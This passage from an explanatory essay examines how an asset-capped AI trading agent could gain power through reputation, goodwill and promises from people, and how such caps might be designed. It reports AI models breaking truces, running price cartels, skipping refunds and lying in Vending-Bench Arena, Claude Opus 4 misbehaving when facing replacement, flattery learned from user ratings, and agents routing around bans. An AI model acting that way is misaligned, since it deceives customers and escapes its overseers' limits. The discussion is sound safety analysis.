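Even a real reputation can support only a limited amount of trust. Suppose ten cafés each pay the trading agent $15,000 in advance. The agent would profit by cheating all ten at once, because it would keep $150,000 and lose a reputation worth $99,000. A café that considered only its own $15,000 would miss this risk. To judge it, the café would have to know what the other nine had paid.

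An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can transfer, so a capped agent could buy one with an established reputation. A check of the agent's cash, goods and securities would not include that reputation. Digital Bytes warns that an agent could instead build up a score and sell the identity to someone who uses it to get credit. Reviewers also seem to rarely correct their feedback. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains no case of a reviewer withdrawing it.

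Agents can also build reputations quickly without a registry. In February 2026 the security company Socket identified an AI agent, "Kai Gritun", that had proposed 103 changes to 95 software projects within days of opening its account on the code-sharing site GitHub. According to Digital Bytes, the agent used these proposals to build up its reputation and promote paid services. The case does not show that the agent sought a reputation on its own initiative.

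### How a lead in reputation grows

Digital Bytes predicts that agents with strong records will get better prices and larger jobs, while those with weak records will be shut out. More jobs bring more ratings, which bring more jobs, so even luck can give an agent a large lead.

Suppose two equally good agents start with one good rating each. Each new customer picks an agent with a probability equal to its share of the ratings, then leaves it another good one. The first customer is equally likely to pick either agent, and the second is twice as likely to pick the agent the first customer chose as the other one. Each agent's share eventually settles, but every final share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so there is an even chance that one agent ends up with at least three quarters of the business. If customers always picked the agent with more ratings, the agent the first customer chose would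 get every later customer too.

An asset cap does not stop a leading agent from using its reputation to stay ahead, because the agent can hand over its profits every month and keep its ratings. Competition may stop it, since a newcomer can cut its prices and some customers like to try alternatives, but an agent with a good name and surplus cash can afford to match those prices.

*Reputation capture* happens when a group of agents gains control of the ratings that everyone relies on. The group could then raise its allies' scores and lower its rivals' without owning anything more. Xiong and colleagues found that flagged reviewers had affected the displayed scores of 26.4% of rated agents on Ethereum and 96.2% on Base. These figures show how little independent feedback there was to outweigh such a group, though they don't mean that a single group was in control.

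In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) list the capture of shared infrastructure among the dangers from populations of agents. They argue that when agents operate on the open internet, the organisation that deployed them can no longer apply the remedies itself. A company that can stop its own agent from buying reviews still can't clean up a public registry.

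### Experiments with agents that remember

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language model agents decide how much of their money to give to a partner, who received twice the amount. The donor could see how its partner had treated others. The best earners in each generation passed their strategies on to new agents. Groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups running on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The value of a good reputation among agents therefore depends partly on which models the other agents use.

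The power a reputation gives also depends on whether others can spot a false one. In Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, some businesses invented credentials or claimed to be popular. Two small open models paid these businesses more as a result, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted.

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents no reputation scores and no instructions about how to treat each other. They ran 24 small worlds of six agents each for up to 25 days. Every agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day to stay in the world plus a little for each call to its model, and could earn more by solving security puzzles. In some worlds, an elected agent decided who got the puzzles.

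The clearest sign that goodwill may be valuable comes from the 12 worlds in the main comparison, where agents with too little energy for the next day's charge received 34 gifts or loans of energy. The transfer covered the charge in 32 cases, and 30 of the recipients were still active afterward. Anyone counting only their own energy would have expected them to leave the world. Zhang and Shang don't establish that past good conduct earned this help, and in two of the 12 worlds nobody transferred anything.

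Promises were less dependable. Across all 24 worlds, agents made 54 promises about access to puzzles and kept 15. The researchers classed only two as strict breaches, and the other 37 were neither kept nor clearly broken. They also counted 18 times when agents withdrew support from an officeholder to hold it to account, which suggests that agents responded to conduct even without a rating system.

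### Spending a reputation in the Arena

Agents may also sacrifice their reputation for money. In the July 2026 round of Vending-Bench Arena, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Vending Times reports that the truces concerned competition between their vending machines, and that Sol also undercut a minimum price it had suggested. According to Andon Labs, Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. It recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later proposed price floors and dividing up the products.

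Refunds are a better measure of dishonesty than broken truces, because a cartel that holds together hurts customers. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over the six games, while Sol paid $655 and still won. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and processing, with no clear penalty.

Opus 5 may have been right about the penalty. Andon Labs lists the day of the week, the season, the weather and the price as influences on sales in the simulation, but doesn't mention how an agent has treated its customers. If that treatment has no effect, g is zero, and refusing any refund is profitable under the formula. Any goodwill left on the last day is also worthless, because the score is the final bank balance. The trade reports don't say when the truces were broken. Truces broken in December would fit the formula, while truces broken in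 March would suggest that the model undervalued its rivals' future cooperation or expected them to cheat first.

Dishonesty wasn't necessary for a high score. GPT-6 Astra has the highest average in the single-agent version, $15,515, and Andon Labs reports that it never lied. Opus 5.5, which averaged $9,235, told a new supplier that it had bought from its previous distributor for months, when it had been about three weeks. A long relationship suggests a reliable customer, so the lie gave it some of the benefit of a reputation it hadn't earned.

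A capped agent that expects to keep trading has an incentive to spend surplus cash on its reputation, because the cap limits how much cash it can keep but doesn't count reputation. It has reason to pay every refund promptly, including some it doesn't owe, and might look like an unusually good shopkeeper.

### The return of GPT-4o

People's attachment to an AI system can change a company's decision even if the system did not plan it. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a companion. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said paying subscribers could keep GPT-4o, and the company restored it within days.

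GPT-4o didn't organise the protest, since it ran as a vast number of separate conversations and had no way to bring its users together. But its popularity was partly due to training. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and traced the problem partly to an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such training can favour behaviour that wins people over even if the model never aims at influence.

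The reprieve lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and it did so despite new protests. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It said it had brought GPT-4o back for subscribers who liked its warmth and for those who needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. The case therefore involves both affection for the model and the difficulty of switching.

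This kind of goodwill delayed a decision but did not control it. An agent with a customer list and an email account could do more with the same goodwill, because it could tell customers when its owner planned to replace it and ask them to object.

### Why a ban would forbid good work

A designer can't keep an agent's influence small just by forbidding it to gain goodwill. An agent that delivers good tea on time at fair prices, as the company deployed it to do, will earn goodwill whether or not it wants any. Limiting its ratings would make things worse, because an agent that had to keep its average score below 90 would have a reason to disappoint a customer whenever the score got too high.

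Judging an agent by its motive rather than the outcome is hard, because the same behaviour can have different motives. The trading agent's $8,000 of discounts looks like an attempt to buy favour, while two years of punctual deliveries look like good work. But shops give discounts for ordinary reasons, and an agent can be punctual because it wants influence later. The cafés may end up equally willing to help in either case. A company could cap discounts and gifts, which have a price, but not courtesy or reliability.

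The company could instead keep the goodwill for itself by having the agent write in the company's name and replacing it from time to time, so that customers become attached to the company. The agent could still draw on that goodwill while in the post, much as it can draw on the company's credit, but it would have more trouble taking the customers with it or turning them against the company.

Giving the agent a new name every month would go too far. It would remove most of the agent's goodwill, but also its $99,000 incentive to deal honestly, because a customer cheated in March couldn't recognise the agent in April. An agent that is honest for its own reasons wouldn't need that incentive, but customers can't easily tell whether they are dealing with such an agent. If the company trades under its own name throughout, it stands to lose the $99,000 when its agent cheats, so it has a reason to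 monitor the agent.

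## Commitments obtained from people

A person or firm makes a *commitment* to an agent when it binds its future conduct, by contract, by promise or by coming to depend on the agent. A commitment is firmer than goodwill, since a café that likes the trading agent may pay in advance one month and refuse the next. Luna's two workers, for example, have agreed to work the shifts it sets, although their legal employer is Andon Labs.

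How long an agent can rely on a commitment depends on what holds the person to it.

| What holds the person | Example | When it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A landlord signs a lease | Breaking the lease costs less than keeping it |
| Conscience | A supplier gives her word that she will serve the agent first | She decides that events excuse her |
| Gratitude | A café owner helps the agent because it once gave him an extra month to pay | He feels he has returned the favour |
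| Fear of loss | A roaster accepts the agent's terms because the agent buys half its output | It finds another buyer |
| Having already reorganised | A carrier has bought a van to suit the agent's deliveries | It finds another use for the van |

A carrier that has promised the agent nothing may still depend on the agent's deliveries to fill its van. A person's reason for continuing to work with the agent can also change over time. A supplier may begin by doing the agent a favour, then plan her next harvest around its orders, and find a year later that she can't stop without a loss.

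### Two promises that cost nothing

Suppose a hotel chain offers the trading agent a large order for the autumn. To fill it, the agent needs enough tea and the storage bay next to its own, which becomes vacant in September. Three other firms want the bay, and the landlord would normally draw lots. The tea comes from a supplier with ten customers. In one year out of five there is a shortage, and only five of the ten get any tea.

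| Promises the agent has | Chance of the bay | Chance of the tea | Chance of filling the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 90% | 22.5% |
| The supplier will serve it first in a shortage | 25% | 100% | 25% |
| The landlord will offer it the bay first | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent pays nothing for either promise, so its counted assets are the same in every row. The supplier's promise alone raises the agent's chance of filling the order by only 2.5 percentage points, but it adds 10 points if the agent already has the landlord's. Real promises are less dependable, but if each held four times in five, and the agent had the same chance as everyone else when one failed, it would still have an 83% chance of filling the order.

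The supplier's promise substitutes for spare stock, so it is worth more to the agent when the cap is tight. It also leaves the supplier's other nine customers worse off in a shortage. They compete for the four remaining lots of tea, so each customer's chance of getting one falls from 50% to 44%.

American courts usually won't enforce a promise made for nothing in return, though they sometimes will if the other side reasonably relied on it. A checker who asked the company's lawyers for a list of its contracts would probably find neither promise on it.

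### How binding oneself changes what others do

The landlord's promise may deter the other firms, much as a right of first refusal on a harvest deters other bidders. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explains why commitments have this effect, using the example of a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows he would pay more, so his refusal isn't convincing. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,001, the house would now cost him $21,001. The seller can see this and has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

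The seller could still pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the tactic works best when the third party is hard to reach. In Schelling's other version, which needs no bet, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months.

An asset cap can strengthen an agent's bargaining position. Suppose a shipment is worth $120,000 to the company, and the seller would accept $90,000. If the seller knows that the agent has only $100,000, can't borrow and can't get the rule changed in time, the seller gains nothing by holding out for $110,000. The agent can therefore get better prices under a publicly known cap than under a secret one. But if the seller has already bound itself to $110,000, there is no sale.

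A promise differs from the buyer's bet because its recipient can release the person who made it, which gives the agent something to trade. If another firm badly wants the bay, the agent can give up its claim in return for a favour, without ever having owned or rented the space.

Schelling also points out that the right to be sued is valuable because it lets a corporation make promises that others will believe. A shop's agent doesn't have this right, so people who exchange promises with it must rely on the company behind it or on the agent's record. The two sides can build that record in small steps. In Schelling's example, two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross if the other does, and each is tempted to let the other pay first and then back out. If they divide the gift into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one payment. The agent might likewise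 ask a supplier to hold one crate for a week, pay on time, then ask for ten crates, and only later ask for priority in a shortage.

### Whether it matters how the agent got the promise

The landlord might offer the agent the bay unprompted, because it pays its rent on time. The agent might persuade him by pointing out that a tenant he knows would save him the cost of advertising. It might deceive him by inventing a better offer from another landlord, or threaten him.

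If the company set the cap to keep the agent's influence small, these promises should all count equally, since each gives the agent the same chance of getting the bay. They may not last equally long, though, since the law generally lets people cancel a contract they entered because of fraud or threats. A commitment obtained by deception may therefore end when the person finds out.

Deception and threats also wrong the landlord, regardless of how much power they give the agent. The company should forbid them outright, because a limit would permit some of them. If the company wants a limit, the limit should cover commitments the agent obtains honestly. Promises that people volunteer are as hard to limit fairly as goodwill.

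Persuasion is harder to classify. An agent can mislead someone with only true statements by leaving out whatever would change the person's mind. It can also make so many claims that nobody has time to check them.

### How well models persuade people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults in total, that tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions. Participants talked by text with a model for about seven minutes on average. The model had instructions to persuade them to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, and not to reveal that aim. A control group discussed a neutral topic, such as recycling. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant submitted a name and email address on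 the petition's website.

Talking to the persuasive model raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised the share of a bonus payment that participants gave to the organisation behind the petition, by 4.9 percentage points.

The second experiment compared eight strategies. One of them, "commitment escalation", led people from shared values to a stated intention and then to an explicit pledge, and raised petition signing by 20.6 points. The most effective strategy let the model mix all the others and raised signing by 23.7 points. Giving people facts about the issue had the smallest effect on signing, 16.2 points, although it was among the best ways to change their opinions. The effect on signing was strongest among people who already supported the petition, which suggests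 that an agent seeking promises would do best to start with suppliers who already like it.

Models can also outperform professionals at persuading people to donate. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had collected money for Save the Children for seven years. After a text conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more.

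About four and a half months later, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The follow-ups didn't test whether people keep promises, and a promise can bind someone who is no longer convinced. But if the landlord's enthusiasm fades as quickly, an agent that persuades him in April has reason to get his signature that month.

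The opinion experiments also show why people's complaints are a poor check on deception. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt it had lied or made things up. A company would have to check what its agent told the landlord, because the landlord may not notice anything wrong. The company could also slow the agent down. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had practised against it.

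All these participants were paid to take part, and they gave up little by signing a petition or giving away part of £1. A supplier that promises one customer priority in a shortage could lose others. The researchers had also told the models to persuade, and none of the models had an asset cap. However, the petition researchers suspect that the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people to engage at all. A trading agent has less trouble with this, because suppliers and landlords answer its messages as part of their work.

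As for coercion, Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that when Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional tests, it strongly preferred to argue for its survival ethically but misbehaved when it had no ethical way to do so. Some later models have threatened rivals in Vending-Bench Arena.

### Promises that developers make to models

Anthropic gives this behaviour as one reason for making promises to its models. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences about future models, but it didn't promise to act on them. Its other reasons include users' attachment to particular models and the possibility,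 which it calls speculative, that models have interests of their own.

Anthropic's promise to keep the weights benefits a model, if models can benefit from anything, but it gives the model no power in the sense used here, because Anthropic will keep the weights whatever the model does. The interviews are different because a model's requests can change what the company does. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who valued particular models. Anthropic then developed a standard process and published a trial support page.

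According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic retired Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. When Opus 3 said it wanted to go on sharing its reflections, Anthropic suggested a blog and agreed to post weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. Opus 3 so gained a public audience without owning anything, though Anthropic can veto an essay and has not committed to the same arrangement for other models.

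No model can sue Anthropic for breaking these promises, so they rest mainly on the company's conscience and its fear of losing its reputation. Schelling notes that staking one's reputation on a promise works only if others can see whether the promise is kept. Subscribers would notice if Opus 3 disappeared from the menu, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the company still has a model's weights. Storing the weights costs little, though, so the company has little to gain by breaking its word.

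### Deals with misaligned AIs

Some researchers want to make much larger promises, to AIs whose goals conflict with people's. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to have more than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI can expect its developers to replace it with a stronger one that may not share its goals, so it might accept a modest but more certain payment.

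A deal would work roughly like this:

1. The developer offers a donation to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests.
2. In return, the AI shows how it is misaligned, stops sabotaging safety research or reports security weaknesses.
3. The developer trains the AI on documents about the deal, so that it knows the terms in other conversations.
4. As the developer confirms that the AI is cooperating, the AI can direct some of the money to any harmless purpose. Most of it stays invested until people can judge the AI's conduct more reliably.

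The foundation would own the money, so a cap on what the AI owns would not count it. But the AI would still have power if it could decide how the trustees spend the money. A developer that uses both caps and deals would be deliberately granting some of this uncounted power in exchange for something it considers more valuable.

The main difficulty is getting the AI to believe the offer. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that people have a lot of control over what an AI knows about its situation, so a real offer can look just like a test. An AI that doubts the offer also needs a larger one. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over and values resources in proportion to their amount. If it is 50% confident that people will honor the offer, it needs one worth more than 2% of what a takeover would bring. If it is only 10% confident, it needs more than 10%. But Redwood Research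 warns that an implausibly generous offer may be even harder to believe.

A developer can make itself more credible by paying promptly for help it can check immediately, setting up the foundation and its funds in advance, and building a record of kept promises. Training AIs on false information makes the developer's offers less credible. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes proposed honesty policies, under which a developer would attach a trusted "honest" label to real offers and compensate AIs it had deceived in safety tests. The developer could not use the label in tests, even when a lie would be useful.

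Even a believable offer of money may not change what an AI does. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do instead of deceiving them. In some versions of the experiment, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. Transformer reports that Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than offering to pass the objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, so for this model at least, being heard may have been enough.

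Payment could also encourage scheming. If a developer offers $5,000 for each proof of past scheming, an AI might scheme more and keep the evidence to sell. It is also unclear who the developer is making the deal with, since an agreement made in one conversation may not bind the model in the next.

### The case for letting AIs own property and make contracts

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* and argue that the law should change to let future AIs as capable as people make contracts, hold property and sue for basic wrongs, as corporations can. They aim to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on AIs being conscious.

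Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI then has reason to resist, and people have reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

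They reject two other remedies. Threatening to punish an AI for harming people adds little if it already expects to be switched off. A right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either, because people can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grow more powerful, and whatever it gives the AI, it takes from people.

Contracts let people and an AI both gain from trade. People might give the AI computing power in exchange for a cure for a disease, then make another deal the next month. Courts can enforce billions of small bargains like these, though they could not enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because the victim could not sue. A side that attacked the other would lose all the gains from later bargains.

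The formula for the value of a reputation, δg/(1 − δ), illustrates this. Suppose trade with people is worth 2 units a month to an AI, and δ is 0.99. Future trade is then worth 198 units. If a successful attack would bring it 500 units and a failed one nothing, an attack with a 20% chance of success is worth 100, so the AI does better to keep trading. At a 60% chance, an attack is worth 300, and trade no longer restrains it. The two options are worth the same when the chance of success is just under 40%.

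Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs might use their rights to gain power, but think this is less likely than it seems because those rights also give AIs a reason to stay peaceful. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could fine it for fraud or violence. They expect people to still have something to sell even if AIs become better at every job, because AIs may prefer to do the most valuable work themselves and pay people to do the rest.

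In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive defends a similar proposal without assuming that AIs will want human labour. If a group of AIs seized everything people owned, each AI would have to worry that the others might take its own property next. An AI with savings would therefore want to protect the whole system of property rights. Guive accepts that this argument fails if one AI quickly outgrows everyone else, or if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rights to protect them from one another.

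If these arguments are right, some commitments from people to AIs are a safeguard, and a tight asset cap could weaken that safeguard. An agent capped at $100,000 can lose at most that much in fines. Once it reaches the cap, further trade is worth little to it, so g in the formula falls towards zero. But the arguments are about AIs that might otherwise fight people for control. The trading agent's company can switch it off, so the company doesn't need to offer it anything to avoid a conflict.

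### Why an AI might not keep its side

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that people shouldn't rely on such bargains. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), considers a young AI that offers people a wonderful future if they let it become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person.

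Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI probably won't value honesty for its own sake. People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this habit arose because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than an instinct for judging when a reputation was at stake. Training an AI is a different process, and they see little reason to expect it to produce the same habit. They add that even an AI with this habit might break its promises to people, since powerful people have often broken their promises to weaker ones.

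The AI would have no practical reason to keep its word either, because nobody could punish it once it was a superintelligence. Even if it could bind itself in advance, people couldn't tell whether it had done so. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car for $8,000 when a working one is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The deal makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. If the salesman can tell that the buyer knows nothing about cars, he will bring out a broken one.

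Promises could work between minds that can inspect each other. Researchers at the institute designed a program called FairBot, which cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. They proved that two FairBots always cooperate, even if their code differs. People can't inspect an AI in this way, let alone the superintelligence it might become.

Salib and Goldstein agree that a single promise of peace is worthless, and rely instead on repeated trade while neither side can easily win. In the example above, such trade keeps the peace when an attack has a 20% chance of success. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI whose attack is almost certain to succeed, and by the same calculation that AI would do better to attack. The two pairs therefore disagree largely about how long the period of trade would last, and whether people could use it to make themselves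 safer.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that weaker AIs may keep their promises, especially if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But they doubt that a weak AI can bind a stronger version of itself, much as adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four. Ordinary businesses could face a mild form of this problem. A supplier might promise the trading agent priority in return for steady orders, only for the company to replace the model a few months later without changing the agent's name. The new model may not keep the old one's promise, but the supplier can sue the company if the promise was part of a contract.

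## Which routes a cap designer could foresee

A supplier's promise to serve the trading agent first in a shortage costs nothing and appears on no list of contracts, but anyone who has run a shop could think of it in advance. That alone doesn't help the designer of a cap much. To foresee a route in a useful sense, the designer has to be able to do four things:

1. Name the route before the agent starts work.
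2. See when the agent is using it.
3. Put a figure on the power it gives.
4. Limit it without making the agent useless.

These abilities don't always go together. A company can read a veto in a signed contract without knowing what the veto is worth, and it can expect its agent to earn goodwill without knowing which cafés feel any.

| Route | Name it? | See it? | Put a figure on it? | Limit it and keep a useful agent? |
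|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Yes. Loans, trade credit and advance payments are ordinary business | Mostly. Lenders keep records, but a loan can begin and end between two checks | Yes. Count what the agent owes and what it could still draw | Yes. Traders often work with a fixed borrowing limit |
| Contracts and options | Mostly. The common types are familiar, but anyone can invent new terms | Mostly, if the company registers every contract. A rival's dependence needs no contract | Partly. A right to buy tea has a quantity, while a veto has none | Mostly. The company can allow some types and approve others case by case |
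| Reputation and goodwill | Yes. Every business has some | Partly. Ratings are public, but gratitude isn't | Only roughly. The estimate depends on how long the business will last | Hardly. Good work creates goodwill, though the company can keep some of it in its own name |
| Commitments from people | Yes as a type, but not each promise | Partly. Spoken promises may leave no record | Rarely. A promise is worth more or less depending on what else the agent has | Partly. The company can ban threats and deceit, but people also volunteer promises |

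A designer could name all four broad types of route, but might find only credit and contracts easy to price. Particular products are harder to foresee. For example, a rule about loans written with bank transfers in mind could miss a service like ClawCredit, which pays an agent's bills without ever giving it money.

The second half overstates how well contracts can be measured, because a right of first refusal and a rival's dependence both have an exposure of zero. Reputation can be priced to some extent, but the estimate for the trading agent falls to about a sixth of its original value if its business has a 5% chance of closing each month. A company would struggle to enforce a $100,000 limit with such an unstable estimate.

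A designer doesn't need to put a price on a power if somebody reviews each case. The company may not know what a veto is worth, but it can require the agent to ask before accepting one. If the agent makes 200 deals a month and each takes ten minutes to review, the reviews take about 33 hours of staff time a month, which uses up part of what the company hoped to save by having an agent.

### Routes that institutions have already met

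The best reason to expect a cap designer to foresee these routes is that people have used all of them before, and institutions have responded. The Basel leverage ratio counts unused promises to lend, position limits count options, and accountants record goodwill when somebody buys a business. Employment contracts often stop departing salespeople from taking customers with them. American federal employees may generally accept unsolicited gifts only if each is worth $20 or less and those from one source total no more than $50 a year, which makes it harder to earn their gratitude that way.

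The nearest precedent for an asset cap is probably the budget of a government department. In the nineteenth century, American departments sometimes signed contracts for more than Congress had given them, and Congress had little choice but to pay. An 1870 law banned such contracts. In 1884 Congress also banned departments from accepting voluntary services except in emergencies, because people who had worked for nothing later asked to be paid. Laws in 1905 and 1906 made departments spread their spending over the year. These rules, now known as the Antideficiency Act, limit cash spending, future obligations and free help.

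A designer could give an agent similar rules on its first day, without repeating the decades of trial and error. But most of these rules came after somebody had used the route they close, and position limits still missed Archegos's swaps. Precedent is therefore a good guide to what an agent with a human trader's skills might do, but a weaker one for an agent that can find arrangements no trader has tried.

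### The nearest permitted substitute

Yudkowsky's main objection to lists of forbidden actions is that a capable agent will look for the allowed action most similar to the forbidden one. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, illustrates this with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, and they penalise every drug on the official list. To get around these penalties, it then considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to administer it, and running an advertising campaign for it.

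In symbols, the AI ranks its options by U₁ and prefers X₁, which the programmers dislike. They subtract a penalty P₁ that covers X₁, giving a new ranking, U₂ = U₁ − P₁. The AI behaves well until it becomes capable enough to consider more options and finds X₂, which has most of what made X₁ attractive but falls just outside P₁.

Something similar could happen with the trading agent, which wants control of $50,000 of tea before it can pay for it:

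- The company forbids bank loans, so the agent takes the tea on 60 days' credit.
- The company forbids unpaid bills, so the agent asks a café to pay in advance.
- The company forbids advance payments, so the agent buys an option.
- The company forbids options, so the agent gets the importer's informal word that he won't sell the tea to anyone else before June.

The agent ends up with less than it wanted, because the importer may break his word. So a ban can be worth having even if the agent gets around it, as long as the substitutes are worse or cost more. How much worse they are depends on the market, which the designer can investigate.

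According to Arbital, the problem depends on three conditions. The AI must be searching for whatever serves its goal, so that it moves to the next option when one is blocked. The setting must be too complicated for anyone to list every similar option, unlike noughts and crosses, where a designer who forbids the centre square can check the other eight and be sure that none is strategically equivalent to it. And the designers must be unable to state exactly what they value.

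Commerce clearly meets the second condition, and a company that can't say how much influence is too much meets the third. Whether a capped agent meets the first depends on its goal. An agent told to make unlimited profit has a reason to look for another route after every ban, while an agent with a bounded goal has much less reason to once it is nearly certain of success. Andon Labs didn't subject its vending agents to a series of bans, so their behaviour is weak evidence about either kind of agent.

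Yudkowsky suggests listing what the AI may do instead of what it may not. The company could allow its agent only to buy tea and coffee, pay on delivery and sell at posted prices. That would rule out loans, options and vetoes, including kinds the company had never heard of, but it would also rule out some good deals. It would do little to limit goodwill, which an agent can earn using only permitted actions.

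In a comment on the page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agreed that adding penalties to a badly chosen goal looks doomed, but doubted that reasonable people would build AI that way. He thought they would more likely avoid giving an AI an explicit goal to maximise. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano's preferred alternative, agents that act as their overseers would approve of, would probably involve the same kind of search. Despite this disagreement, both reject adding penalties to a badly chosen goal, and a profit-seeking agent told to "make as much money as you can, but hold no more than $100,000" is very close to that design.

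### What happened after caps on campaign money

When a cap blocks one way of gaining influence, people turn to others, as they have with limits on election money. In the United States, federal law limits what a donor may give directly to a candidate. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress could not limit what candidates or independent supporters spend. Since 2010, donors have been able to give unlimited sums to "super PACs", groups that campaign for candidates without coordinating with them.

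*Campaign Finance and Political Polarization* (2015), by the political scientists Raymond La Raja and Brian Schaffner, describes how much more a donor can give through a group that a contribution cap doesn't cover. In the 2012 election, a donor could give a candidate at most about $5,000. The casino owner Sheldon Adelson gave $20 million, about 4,000 times as much, to a super PAC that supported Newt Gingrich for president. Gingrich still lost the Republican nomination, so getting around a cap doesn't guarantee the result the donor wanted.

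La Raja and Schaffner use the term "hydraulic principle" for the tendency of blocked money to flow elsewhere. They compared American states and found that where the law limited gifts to candidates but not to parties, the number and total value of donations to parties were 57% higher on average. Where states limited gifts to parties too, partisans turned to independent campaigning. The 57% is relative to what parties would otherwise have received, so it doesn't measure how much of the blocked money was redirected. States with different laws may also differ in other ways, although La Raja and Schaffner checked several and found no clear differences.

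About half the states banned independent election spending by corporations until the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision invalidated those bans in 2010. Spencer and Wood (2014), in *Citizens United, States Divided*, found that independent spending then rose in both groups of states, but more than twice as much in those that had had a ban. The bans had therefore been holding this kind of spending down. The comparison doesn't settle whether donors had been using the money in some other way while the bans were in force.

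A Brazilian reform offers better evidence that a cap can work. *Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) examines spending limits in the 2016 mayoral elections. Each candidate could spend R$100,000 or 70% of the most that anyone in the same town had spent at the previous election, whichever was higher. Because the government adjusted these two amounts differently for inflation, towns just either side of the dividing line had quite different limits, about R$108,000 and R$134,000. These towns were otherwise similar, so differences in their elections were probably due to the cap.

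A 25% lower limit led to 9% more candidates, who were on average 40% less wealthy. It also cut the share of mayors who won re-election by 11 percentage points. If rich candidates and sitting mayors had replaced the missing money with something equally useful, the lower limit would have made little difference to who ran and who won.

Besides a candidate's own payments, Brazil's cap counted party spending on the candidate's behalf, transfers to other candidates, and the estimated value of gifts in kind. Candidates had to use a separate bank account and report every transaction within 72 hours. Anyone who exceeded the limit faced a fine of five to ten times the excess and an eight-year ban from running for office.

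Candidates also had fewer substitutes to turn to. Brazil had no political action committees, and parties received free television and radio time according to their share of seats in Congress, so candidates couldn't buy more. This suggests that the designer of an asset cap should count in-kind help and spending by allies, and close off the most obvious alternatives, before lowering the limit.

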